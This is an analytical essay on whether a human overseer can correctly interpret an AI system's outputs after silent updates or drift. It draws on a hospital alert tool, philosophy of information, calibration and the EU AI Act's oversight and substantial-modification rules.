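# Interpreting an AI system's output without a reference for whether it is still the authorized system

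## The overseer's task and the argument that it cannot be done without a reference

Human oversight of an AI system means giving a person the job of monitoring the system in use and the power to intervene when something goes wrong. Hospitals, banks and public authorities use it as a safeguard, and in some places the law requires it. This overseer works mostly from the system's outputs, such as scores, recommendations, drafts and alerts. To interpret them, the overseer has to know something about the system, and much of that knowledge dates from when it was tested and approved, before it went live.

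The overseer reads today's output on the assumption that the system is still the one that passed the tests. That assumption may be false, because companies change AI systems after approval, sometimes without changing the name, and the world around a system changes as well. If nothing apart from the outputs confirms the assumption, can the overseer still read them correctly, and can the overseer know that the reading is correct? These are separate questions because people are often right about things they are in no position to know.

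### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital buys a tool to flag patients who are likely to deteriorate. Tools of this kind are common. The tool computes a risk score from the vital signs and laboratory results in each patient's electronic record, and puts a flag beside the patient's name when the score passes a threshold. Before adopting it, the hospital ran the tool on its own wards for a while and compared the flags with what happened to the patients. A clinical safety committee reviewed the comparison and approved the tool. On each shift, a senior nurse acts as overseer. She reads the flags, decides which patients need a doctor at the bedside, and can override a flag or have the tool switched off.

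The trial, her training, and months of flags on her own ward have taught the nurse how much to worry about a flag. Calibration is the match between what people take an output to indicate and how often that turns out to be true. Ground truth is what was actually the case, determined independently of the system. Here it is whether the patient deteriorated, which the staff can establish by examining the patient.

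### What the system consists of, and how it changes under the same name

It is natural to think of an AI system as a model, meaning a trained network with its millions or billions of numerical weights. The outputs depend on a good deal more than that. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes that companies make after release into three layers:

- **Model layer.** The weights change through further training, through distillation (training one model to imitate another), or through quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run).
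- **System layer.** This takes in the system prompt, which is the standing text of instructions that the model receives with every request, along with safety filters, the retrieval component that fetches documents, the tools the model can use, the routing of requests between models, and the computing budget for each answer.
- **Surface layer.** A company's chatbot and its programming interface can behave differently under one product name, and a provider can swap one model for another in the middle of a session.

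A system's configuration is everything that shapes its outputs, including the serving software and the hardware. For the hospital tool, that includes the alert threshold and the code that converts the laboratory's units into the tool's inputs. The authorized system is the system in a configuration, or a range of configurations, that someone entitled to approve it has approved for this use. A range is more realistic, since approving only one configuration would mean a new approval for every security patch. EU law calls a change big enough to need a new assessment a "substantial modification".

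A product's name does not reliably identify its configuration. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model as "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. Google tells customers of its Vertex AI cloud service that an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable model. The configuration also depends on the host. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter that OpenAI's own interface lacks, so customers of the two get different behavior from the same underlying model.

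DeepSeek published release notes, so a customer who read them could have kept up with the changes. A silent update is a change that materially affects a deployed system's behavior and that nobody publicly discloses. Replacing a safety filter without telling anyone counts, even if the weights stay the same. It is hard to say how often silent updates happen because they are undisclosed, but Abraham and Bucknall could measure what providers do disclose. All nine of the model providers in their sample offered versioned identifiers and seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering a request was the one in the published evaluation. When a provider's interface returns a version label, the customer has to trust that it is accurate. One researcher did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The scoring relied on public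 documents and ordinary access, so the result concerns what outsiders can check. A provider may keep excellent internal records, and a hospital with a well-drafted contract might see some of them.

Change can also come from outside the configuration. If the hospital opens a cancer ward, or doctors start treating flagged patients earlier so that fewer of them deteriorate, a flag indicates something different even though no one has touched the tool. Engineers usually reserve "drift" for statistical changes like these. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes it as a departure of the incoming data, or of the relation between inputs and outputs, from the conditions in which the developers built the model. A broader sense is more useful for an overseer, because the nurse has the same problem whether the vendor retrained the model or the patients changed. Drift here means any change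 after approval in how the system behaves or in how its outputs relate to the world.

### What an overseer needs to know

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for oversight that reduces risk. The overseer needs causal power (a stop button that works), self-control (a nurse at the end of a double shift may lack it), fitting intentions (she wants to prevent the harm) and epistemic access. They define epistemic access as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which includes what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong and what an intervention would bring about. They allow the overseer to be ignorant of a great deal as long as she knows enough to do the job.

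The phrase "which state it is in" matters most here. A nurse who knows very well how the tool worked in March, but doesn't know that the vendor replaced the model in June, seems to lack some of the access that Sterz and colleagues have in mind. Whether she still knows enough depends on how much the replacement changed.

Markus Langer and Kevin Baum also worked with a larger group on a successor framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread over several people, in which someone monitors an AI system and intervenes to keep its risks acceptably low. The framework has three layers. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs as they arrive, like a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic overseers look at aggregate behavior over days or weeks and can have the system retrained.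 Compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. The nurse belongs to the real-time layer. A clinical safety officer who reviews a quarter's worth of flags against patient outcomes belongs to the systemic layer and has evidence the nurse lacks during a shift.

Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as observing a system's behavior and outputs "against relevant benchmarks", such as performance thresholds or professional norms. It succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it properly. Their examples of useful information include departures from the expected distribution of outputs, discrepancies between outputs and valid external benchmarks, and signs that the setting no longer resembles the one in which the developers trained the model. All of these are comparisons, so the overseer needs a reference to compare the output with. The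 framework makes this reference a precondition of good monitoring but leaves open what an overseer can still do without one.

### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act, which the European Union published in 2024, turns part of this into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in medicine, hiring, credit and public administration. The key provision is the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026. Under its fourth paragraph, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Two of them bear directly on the problem:

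- Under point (a), overseers must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to "duly monitor its operation", which includes detecting and addressing "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".
- Under point (c), they must be able "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", with due regard to the tools and methods they have for interpreting it.

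The remaining points concern awareness of automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and the ability to disregard the output or stop the system. Sterz and colleagues read points (a) and (c) as requiring epistemic access, which seems right.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, the organization that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The provider writes those instructions for the system as assessed. If the system has since changed and the instructions have not, even a conscientious overseer will be monitoring it against a description of the earlier system.

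Nobody has settled how to test whether an overseer meets these standards. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists, which take few resources but may prove little, with experiments on real overseers, which are informative but resource-intensive. The questions they leave open include how often to repeat such experiments, for instance after each update to the system.

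The duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation available on EUR-Lex, moved their starting date to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Older guides to the Act give an outdated starting date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk rules. Medical devices stay in the Annex I group, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, so the duties will likely apply to the hospital tool from August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

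Systems already on the market when the rules start are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So if a private hospital installs its tool in 2027, whether Article 14 ever applies could depend on whether the design has changed, which the vendor would know but the nurse might not.

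### The argument

There is a short argument that an overseer in the nurse's position cannot do what points (a) and (c) describe. It is a reconstruction from ideas in the work on oversight and on changing AI systems, although one premise comes more from philosophy than from either.

The closest published problem to the overseer's is update opacity, Hatherley's term, which Ferrario and Hatherley develop. Update opacity occurs when expert users cannot explain why the current version of a model gives one output for an input when an earlier version gave another. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that users calibrate to a system over time, and that their mental model can stay anchored to its earlier state after it changes. They propose selective disclosure, because telling users about every change would overwhelm them and telling them nothing would undermine their grounds for relying on the system.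 The argument here concerns an earlier question, which is whether the system has changed at all. A nurse rarely sees two versions of the tool process the same patient data, so she may never see a discrepancy to explain.

A plausible output is one that a competent overseer who saw only that output would accept as normal. An independent reference is evidence about the system, or about the truth of its outputs, that does not come from those outputs or from the overseer's impression of them. Candidates include ground truth about past patients, a baseline sample, and an attestation. A baseline sample is a set of outputs recorded from the system at approval and kept for later comparison. An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which software and model produced an output.

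The premises are:

1. What an output indicates depends on the condition of the system that produced it.
2. A reading of an output is correct only by a standard independent of the reader's impression that it is correct.
3. A system can drift while its output stays plausible.
4. An overseer without an independent reference has only the outputs and an impression of them.

People might draw either of two conclusions from these:

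- **The strong conclusion:** an overseer without an independent reference cannot read the output correctly.
- **The weak conclusion:** an overseer without an independent reference cannot know that the reading is correct.

Suppose a flag appears beside a patient's name. How much it should worry the nurse depends on whether the tool still works as it did at approval (premise 1). The flag could look ordinary either way (premise 3), and she has nothing else to judge by (premise 4), so her evidence may be the same whether or not the tool has drifted. The weak conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a person who cannot tell two situations apart does not know which one she is in.

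The strong conclusion depends on premise 2, that a reading needs an independent standard to count as correct. This premise is ambiguous. It could mean that a standard has to exist somewhere, for example in what later happens to the patient, or that the nurse herself has to have it. She has no such standard, so the second meaning implies the strong conclusion that nothing makes her reading correct. The first meaning does not.

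The difference between the two conclusions is clearest when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the tool is exactly as the committee approved it, the patients are much like those in the trial, and the nurse gives a flag the weight it deserves. On the weak conclusion, she has read the flag correctly but cannot know that she has. Her oversight could work well for years, and she could not tell when it stopped working. On the strong conclusion, she has not read the flag correctly even in this case, so no provider could fulfil point (c) of Article 14 without also supplying a reference. The weak conclusion still allows point (c) to be fulfilled and is a problem mainly for point (a), which requires that she be able to detect when something is wrong.

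## What it means to interpret an output correctly

Premise 1 is that what an output indicates depends on the condition of the system that produced it. Whether that is true depends on what "interpret" means. The duty to interpret the output correctly, in Article 14, point (c), could cover at least three activities.

Suppose the hospital tool's manual defines a flag as "high risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours". A nurse who knows this definition understands what the flag means. She can also judge how likely the patient is to deteriorate, based on how often flagged patients do, or explain why the tool produced the flag, for example by finding that falling blood pressure pushed the score over the threshold. She may manage one of these and fail at the others. On her first day, she may know the definition but not whether half of flagged patients deteriorate or one in twenty. A year later,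 she may know that rate but still not know how the tool computes its score.

An explanation of why the tool raised a flag is a claim about the tool, so it depends on the tool's condition, while the message mostly doesn't. It is harder to tell whether the indication depends on the tool's condition, and the indication matters most to an overseer because she acts on it.

### Messages and evidence

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. Someone who says that a patient's spots mean measles, in the natural sense, cannot add that the patient doesn't have measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full in the non-natural sense, and a passenger can say so while adding that the conductor has made a mistake and the bus isn't full. Grice traced non-natural meaning to what people intend others to recognize. He admitted that traffic lights fit this account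 awkwardly, because a red light means stop even though it would be odd to say that anyone meant something by that particular change to red. He still thought that the light's meaning involved some reference to somebody's intentions.

An alert flag, like a traffic light, gets its meaning from convention. Nobody at the vendor means anything by tonight's flag on bed 12, but the designers decided what flags would mean and the hospital trained its staff accordingly. That convention exists in manuals and training, outside the tool, so a fault in the tool doesn't change what the flag means. Similarly, three rings on a bus bell still mean "full" when the conductor is wrong.

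The nurse also uses the flag as evidence, as a doctor uses spots. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* argues that instruments that display information in words or conventional symbols blur Grice's distinction between natural and non-natural meaning. A flag has both kinds of meaning at once. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) offers a related distinction that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A signal's informational content is how probable each state of the world is, given the signal. Its functional content is the state of the world that makes responding to the signal worthwhile, and so keeps the practice going. A vervet monkey's alarm call can have the functional content "snake" even if most calls are false alarms, because running for the trees is useful when there is a snake.

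Suppose a language model summarizes a patient's notes and the summary mentions no allergies. Anyone who reads English can understand the summary, but how confidently they can infer that the notes record no allergies depends on how reliably the model includes allergies when they are recorded.

### The hospital example in figures

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. The vendor then changes the tool without notice, for example with an update that garbles one of the laboratory inputs.

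| | Approved tool | After the silent change |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a flag | 67 | 67 |
| Of these, patients who deteriorate | 18 (27%) | 9 (13%) |
| Of these, patients who stay well | 49 | 58 |
| Patients without a flag | 933 | 933 |
| Of these, patients who deteriorate | 2 (0.2%) | 11 (1.2%) |

The nurse sees as many flags as before, with the same wording, but a flagged patient is now half as likely to deteriorate. The risk for an unflagged patient has changed even more in proportion, rising from about 1 in 470 to about 1 in 85, which matters if the staff check on unflagged patients less often. The hospital could discover these changes by following up its patients, but the nurse can't see them on the screen.

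The percentages are realistic. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports on a live hospital deployment in which 16% of alerts from NEWS2, a conventional early-warning score, were correct, compared with 60% of red alerts from a newer model.

The risk that a flag indicates can also fall without any change to the tool. The approved tool catches 90% of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If those rates hold but only 10 patients in 1,000 will deteriorate, the tool will flag 9 of them and about 50 others, so a flag will indicate a risk of about 15%. Something like this happened to a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found that the score's flags were less often correct in 2021 than in 2016, and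 linked this partly to a drop in how often patients were hospitalized or died. Premise 1 is therefore incomplete, because what an output indicates depends on both the system and the setting.

### Dretske's channel conditions

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the best-known account of how one thing can carry information about another. Roughly, a signal carries the information that something is true only if its probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but lower given that knowledge alone (Dretske 1983, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*). A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some.

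This looks too strict to meet, since springs weaken and wires corrode. Dretske answered that talk of information always takes some things as fixed, which he called the channel conditions. When people read a voltmeter, they treat the spring and the wiring as constant and don't count their possible failure as noise. He conceded that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to treat this way.

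For the hospital tool, the configuration takes the place of the spring. A flag has the significance that the trial established only while the configuration stays the same, whether or not anyone notices a change, because information is objective on Dretske's account. This is the best theoretical support for premise 1. It is less clear that anyone is entitled to treat an AI system's configuration as fixed. Springs last for years, whereas a provider may replace the model behind a product name several times a year, as DeepSeek did.

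The channel also includes the supply of data to the model, so a laboratory that starts sending its results an hour later has changed the channel. *Validation is not enough*, which followed clinical AI systems after deployment, found that worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which measurements were available than with changes in the patient population.

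Dretske's definition is a problem in the nurse's case because it requires certainty. Her flag is right at most 27% of the time, so by his standard it never carried the information that a patient would deteriorate, and the silent change removed no such information. He required certainty partly because, if someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, so it would be odd to say you have the information that it is. He also wanted information to survive being passed along a chain, and a chain of links that are each 91% reliable can be less than 90% reliable from end to end.

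Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that this decay is to be expected in the real world. Counters of radioactive particles miss some particles and register others that aren't there, yet it would be absurd to claim that an experiment with one conveys no information. Suppes seems right about this. *Information Without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini, 2010) requires only that a signal raise the probability of what it is about. A ringing doorbell carries the information that there is probably a visitor, even when children have rung it and run away. By the same reasoning, the 49 patients who get a flag from the approved tool and stay well don't show that the nurse misread their flags.

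Raising the probability is a weak requirement, and the flag meets it both before and after the change, but the size of the increase has changed. Engineers measure the increase as the logarithm of the probability given the signal divided by the probability without it, a formula set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. The flag used to raise a patient's estimated risk from 2% to 27%, which is about 3.7 bits of information. Now it raises the estimate to only 13%, or about 2.7 bits, which is one bit less because the risk it indicates has halved.

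The remaining objection to premise 1 draws on Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, which measures changes in probability relative to background data and drops Dretske's requirement that information be independent of minds. The nurse's background data are the same after the silent change, so someone could hold that, for her, the flag still indicates a 27% chance of deterioration. That may well be the reasonable thing for her to believe, but it will lead her to expect 18 of the 67 flagged patients to deteriorate when only 9 will.

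### A thermometer with the wrong label

A reading can also go wrong without losing information. Suppose an outdoor thermometer has an indoor display marked °C, and someone switches the scale to Fahrenheit without changing the label. If the display shows 10, anyone indoors will think it is a cool day, but it is −12 °C outside and the pipes may freeze.

This mislabeled thermometer has lost no information. Dretske thought his thermometer informed him about his room because it would not have read 72 °F unless the room was at that temperature. The mislabeled one meets the same condition, since it would not show 10 unless it was −12 °C outside. Someone who knows about the switch can subtract 32 and divide by 1.8 to recover the exact temperature, but someone who doesn't will get every reading wrong except −40, where the two scales meet and they will be right by luck.

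People who study measurement distinguish an instrument's indication, such as the digits on a display, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the thing measured. (What a flag "indicates", in the ordinary sense, is closer to the outcome.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that inferring the outcome from the digits requires assumptions about the instrument, its calibration, the scale and the unit. The switch made the assumption about the scale false but didn't change the physics.

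The remedy depends on which kind of failure has occurred. If the nurse learns of the silent change, she can give each flag half the weight, but that won't identify the nine patients the old tool would have caught. In other cases, a new label is enough. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside alert system whose threshold, under drift, "ceases to mean what it meant at the development site". The remedy there is to refit the conversion from scores to probabilities on local outcomes, without retraining the underlying models. Ferrario and Hatherley note more generally that changes to thresholds, data processing or interfaces can alter either a system's outputs or how users ought to interpret them.

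### Calibration as the measure

The person reading the thermometer and the nurse make the same sort of mistake, because both use a conversion that fitted an earlier state of the instrument. Calibration measures the size of that mistake, and so how correctly the nurse interprets her flags. If she takes a flag to mean a 27% risk, her reading is correct for the approved tool but off by 13 or 14 percentage points for the changed one.

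In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) used this kind of measure on 200 people. Each participant saw an AI's answer to a visual task, along with its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The task itself gave no usable clue, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence figures indicated. The AI's calibration varied between groups. On the distributions the researchers used, an answer with a stated confidence of 50% was almost always wrong if it came from the overconfident AI and almost always right if it came from the underconfident one, so the correct reading of "50%" depends on which AI produced it. With feedback after every trial, people in both groups learned how to interpret their AI's confidence and were judging 87% or 88% of answers correctly by the end.

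Calibration applies to a class of outputs, so no single patient's outcome can show that a reading of 27% was wrong. A useless reading can also meet the standard. A nurse who ignored the flags and put everyone's risk at 2% would be perfectly calibrated across the ward. Readings therefore need to be calibrated for each kind of output, and an average can hide a failure for one kind. Li and Steyvers average the gap between perceived and actual accuracy over all trials, weighted by how often each confidence level occurs. If the nurse keeps interpreting flags and their absence as she did before the change, the same calculation gives an average error of only 1.8 percentage points per patient, even though the tool now misses more than five times as many cases.

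Hospitals may also be monitoring discrimination instead of calibration. Discrimination, which developers often report, is how well a tool ranks sicker patients above healthier ones. A tool can keep ranking patients well while its risk figures become wrong, just as the mislabeled thermometer still ranks days from coldest to warmest. *Validation is not enough* found that calibration worsened earlier and more than discrimination did. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several retraining schedules and found an average calibration error of 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 with none. That difference is modest, and much drift is probably about this size.

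### Where the premise fails or weakens

Some outputs contain everything the reader needs to judge them. If a system produces a short proof and the reader can follow each step, the proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. A silent update might make valid proofs rarer, but it can't make this one invalid. Dretske's theory doesn't cover such cases because he limited it to facts that could have been otherwise. On the classic theory of semantic information, logical truths carry no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) lists this result among the theory's problems, because people evidently do learn things from deductions. They learn these things from the steps, regardless of the system's track record.

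The exception is narrower than it looks. Suppose the hospital's system calculates that a 70-kilogram patient needs 1,050 milligrams of a drug dosed at 15 milligrams per kilogram. The nurse can check the multiplication in her head, but not whether the patient weighs 70 kilograms or whether 15 is the right figure for this drug. If the system supplied those numbers, premise 1 applies to them in full. It also applies to a proof too long for the reader to follow, which she can accept only by relying on the system's record. Drafts are a more common exception, because a nurse who asks for a polite letter can see whether it is polite.

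Coarse readings also remain correct through considerable drift. "Patients with a flag are at higher risk than patients without one" was true of the approved tool and is true of the changed one. If the ward sends a doctor whenever the risk is above 10%, a nurse who still believes that a flag means a 27% risk, when it now means 13%, will do the right thing for every flagged patient. The harm is among the unflagged patients. The less precise a reading has to be, the less it depends on the system's exact condition, so premise 1 is best seen as a matter of degree. Many configuration changes, such as a typical security patch, will make no difference to any reading the overseer needs.

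### Explanations from the same system

Vendors often show an explanation beside an output, such as the measurements that contributed most to a risk score. The explanation comes from the same configuration as the output, so it may not help a nurse judge whether a flag is right. If the update garbled the laboratory input, the screen may list an abnormal laboratory result as the main reason for the flag. That explanation would accurately describe how the tool reached its score, even if the patient's actual result is normal.

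Old explanations don't fit a new system very well either. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a set of financial transactions and retrained versions of it on later periods. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced its five highest-ranked features with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. The original detector's explanations still picked out features that mattered to the retrained versions, but they were consistently less faithful than new explanations. The original detector's explanations also gave little sign that its performance was getting worse. Between the first later period and the last, its F1 score, which combines missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, while the share of importance that its explanations gave to their top five features barely changed, from 0.18 to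 0.17. The study covers one dataset and one type of detector, but the conclusion that an explanation is specific to the model that produced it seems likely to hold more widely.

A language model's explanations of itself can sometimes keep up with changes in its behavior. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how their own answers would change if, for example, someone removed a hint from the question. The training examples described an earlier version of the model, and the model's behavior shifted somewhat during training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the worry that a model in this position is increasingly explaining a model other than itself. But when Guo and colleagues also trained the model to stay close to its earlier behavior, its explanations followed the behavioral change that remained. Where the old and new behavior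 called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behavior in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks. Without the extra training, the explanations fitted the earlier version better.

Explanations cannot by themselves assure an overseer that the system is still the authorized one. If they change with the system, each one accurately describes whatever system is now running, authorized or not. If they lag behind, she gets a description of the authorized system beside the output of a different one, which is worse. Experiments would have to show whether explanations make people more alert to a change.

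A nurse can use the reasons an AI tool displays to decide what to check. If the tool lists a breathing rate of 30 as the reason for flagging a patient, she can count the patient's breaths. Her count is an independent reference because it doesn't come from the tool, but it only tests that one input, not the weight the tool gave it.

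## When a changed system is still the authorized one

If the meaning of a flag depends on the tool's condition, the nurse needs the tool to be in the condition she learned about. But the assurance she is most likely to get is that the hospital is still running the authorized system. Authorization is a decision, and it doesn't guarantee that the tool is unchanged, correct or safe, although people may reasonably believe all of these on the day of the approval.

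### Authorized, unchanged, correct and safe

A system can become less accurate without changing. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) gives the example of a celebrity who falls ill with a rare condition. The publicity sends many more people to their doctors, and a diagnostic model trained on data from years when the condition was rarer may do worse on the new mix of patients, even though the model is the same.

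The surroundings that change can include another AI system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital with four connected tools from different vendors. One tool scores each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and flags those who deteriorate. It uses a tighter alert threshold for patients whose surgical risk was high and a looser one for low-risk patients, to reduce false alarms. The scoring tool's vendor then releases a routine update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The ward tool itself has not changed, but nobody has validated it on the new scores, so it may now work worse.

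An approved update can also change what the outputs indicate. In a hypothetical case from Ferrario and Hatherley, a tool for emergency stroke care reads brain scans and clinical data, then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist center, or monitoring and reassessing them. After eight months of use, the hospitals' scanners get new firmware, so the vendor retrains the tool on recent cases and adjusts its threshold. Overall performance improves slightly, and the tool stays within the limits of its original assessment. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and borderline cases flip between treatment and transfer more often. What doctors had learned about interpreting a transfer recommendation for such a patient is no longer quite accurate.

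An unapproved change can be an improvement. Suppose an engineer at the nurse's hospital notices that the tool handles one laboratory value badly, and fixes it without asking the committee or the vendor. The tool used to flag 67 patients in 1,000, of whom 18 deteriorated. Now it flags 59, of whom 19 deteriorate. It catches more patients with fewer false alarms, but it is no longer the authorized system. The nurse still takes a flag to mean a 27% risk, when the right figure is now 32%. The committee would still have good reason to object, because the engineer could not have known that the change was an improvement until someone counted the outcomes, and it could have garbled the input instead.

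An authorized tool is not necessarily safe. The committee approved a tool that misses two deteriorating patients in twenty, presumably because it thought the tool would make the ward safer, and the committee may have been wrong. Approval also covers only a particular use. A tool that is safe on a surgical ward could be dangerous on a children's ward, where nobody has approved it, even though its configuration would be the same.

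### The unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users found that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the prompt without authorization, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

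xAI blamed the prompt both times. The weights could have stayed exactly the same while Grok stopped being a system that the company had authorized, and deleting a few lines was enough to restore it. Anyone who had compared the weights before and after would have found no difference.

If the right people at xAI had approved the same instructions, the same replies would have come from an authorized system. Authorization depends partly on what people decided, so even a complete description of the configuration cannot establish whether the system is authorized without a record of who approved what.

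Whether a changed system is still authorized also depends on whose approval is meant. xAI can authorize a new prompt for Grok, but if a hospital built a tool on Grok, xAI's approval would not count as the hospital's. A vendor, a hospital committee and a regulator may each have approved a different range of configurations. The committee's approval matters most to the nurse, because her idea of what a flag indicates first came from the trial on which the committee based its approval.

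### Three tests of sameness

The strictest test of whether a system is still the authorized one is whether its configuration is identical. Engineers can check this for software by computing a hash, a short string derived from a file's contents that will almost certainly differ if even one bit of the file does. The test requires no judgment about which differences matter, but by this standard even a security patch creates a new system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, connects the test to the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after its owners replace its planks.

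A less strict test is whether the system still behaves within approved limits. In Ferrario's version, an AI system remains the same over time if its function, profile and level all stay the same. The function is what the system is for. The profile lists the requirements for working properly, such as accuracy, robustness, fairness and explainability, and the level grades how well the system meets them overall. In a toy example from Ferrario and Hatherley, accuracy is the only requirement and the grade changes at 0.68 and at 0.90. On Ferrario's criterion, a system whose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91 is still the same system, but one whose accuracy falls from 0.91 to 0.89 is not.

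On this account, a vendor could replace the entire model and still have the same system, provided the new model met the same requirements to the same grade. A tool that nobody had touched would become a different one if the patients changed enough to lower its grade, and so would a tool that improved enough to raise its grade. These are strange claims about identity, but the verdict about changed patients is useful to an overseer, because the tool she was trained on is in effect gone. The harder problem is that somebody has to choose the requirements, measurements and cut-offs, and Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method settles those choices.

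Ferrario applies the criterion to a triage system in an emergency department. During a respiratory outbreak that mainly affects older patients, the vendor retrains the model every night for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, which tells doctors what would have had to be different for a patient to get a higher priority. The hospital's data engineers make their own changes through a separate interface, outside the vendor's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable and the vendor insists that the system is the same, but many of the clinicians believe it is substantially different and want a full reassessment. Ferrario agrees with the clinicians unless the vendor had planned for such changes, because the additions changed the list of requirements itself.

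Vendors can gain from either answer in such disputes. Here the vendor says the system is the same and avoids a costly reassessment. In Ferrario's other example, a vendor sells two equally accurate border-control systems to two airports, and says they are different systems so that it can charge far more for the faster one.

### What EU law counts as a new system

The remaining test is legal status, which depends on a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the AI Act's requirements. The provider of a high-risk system must complete this assessment before the system goes on the EU market. Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or modify the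 purpose for which it was assessed. Under *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, a system changed in this way counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. A new operating system is one example of a change that may affect compliance.

Some systems continue to learn in use or are regularly retrained. If the provider specified and documented the permitted changes at the initial assessment, they do not count as substantial modifications, even when they alter how the system performs. Legal approval therefore covers a range, and the provider proposes how wide it is. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, since a broad initial assessment means fewer reassessments later. A wider range also means that an overseer learns less from hearing that the system is still within it.

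Many ordinary updates fall in between, and their status is unclear. CERRE considers a retailer's tool for screening job applicants. The retailer might retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for some demographic groups. It might adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, using controls that the vendor supplied. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on where to draw the line. CERRE wants them to leave routine updates outside the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. This concern is reasonable, though CERRE's corporate members share it.

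Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe a hypothetical company whose chatbot gives advice in credit assessment. Three weeks after the chatbot's conformity assessment, the company rebuilds the document index it retrieves from, and its hallucination rate rises from 4% to 9%. Paul and Nandy hold that this triggers no reassessment, because the weights have not changed. That reading seems too narrow. The definition covers any change to an AI system, not only a change to its weights, and an error rate that has more than doubled could well affect compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement. Their worry is still fair in practice, because a company that watches only for new weights will not consider whether a rebuilt index requires reassessment.

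Unlike Ferrario's test, the law's test applies only to changes in the system. This matters to the nurse because new patients can make the flags less reliable without the system having been modified. That case falls under post-market monitoring, the provider's duty to keep collecting evidence that the system still complies. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dropped a planned binding template for the monitoring plan and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

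The table applies all three tests to some of the cases so far, on the assumption that each system is high-risk under the Act.

| What happens | Identical configuration? | Behavior within approved limits? | Same system in EU law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security patch leaves the outputs as they were | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patients change and the tool stays the same | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| The vendor retrains the stroke tool as planned | No | Yes | Yes |
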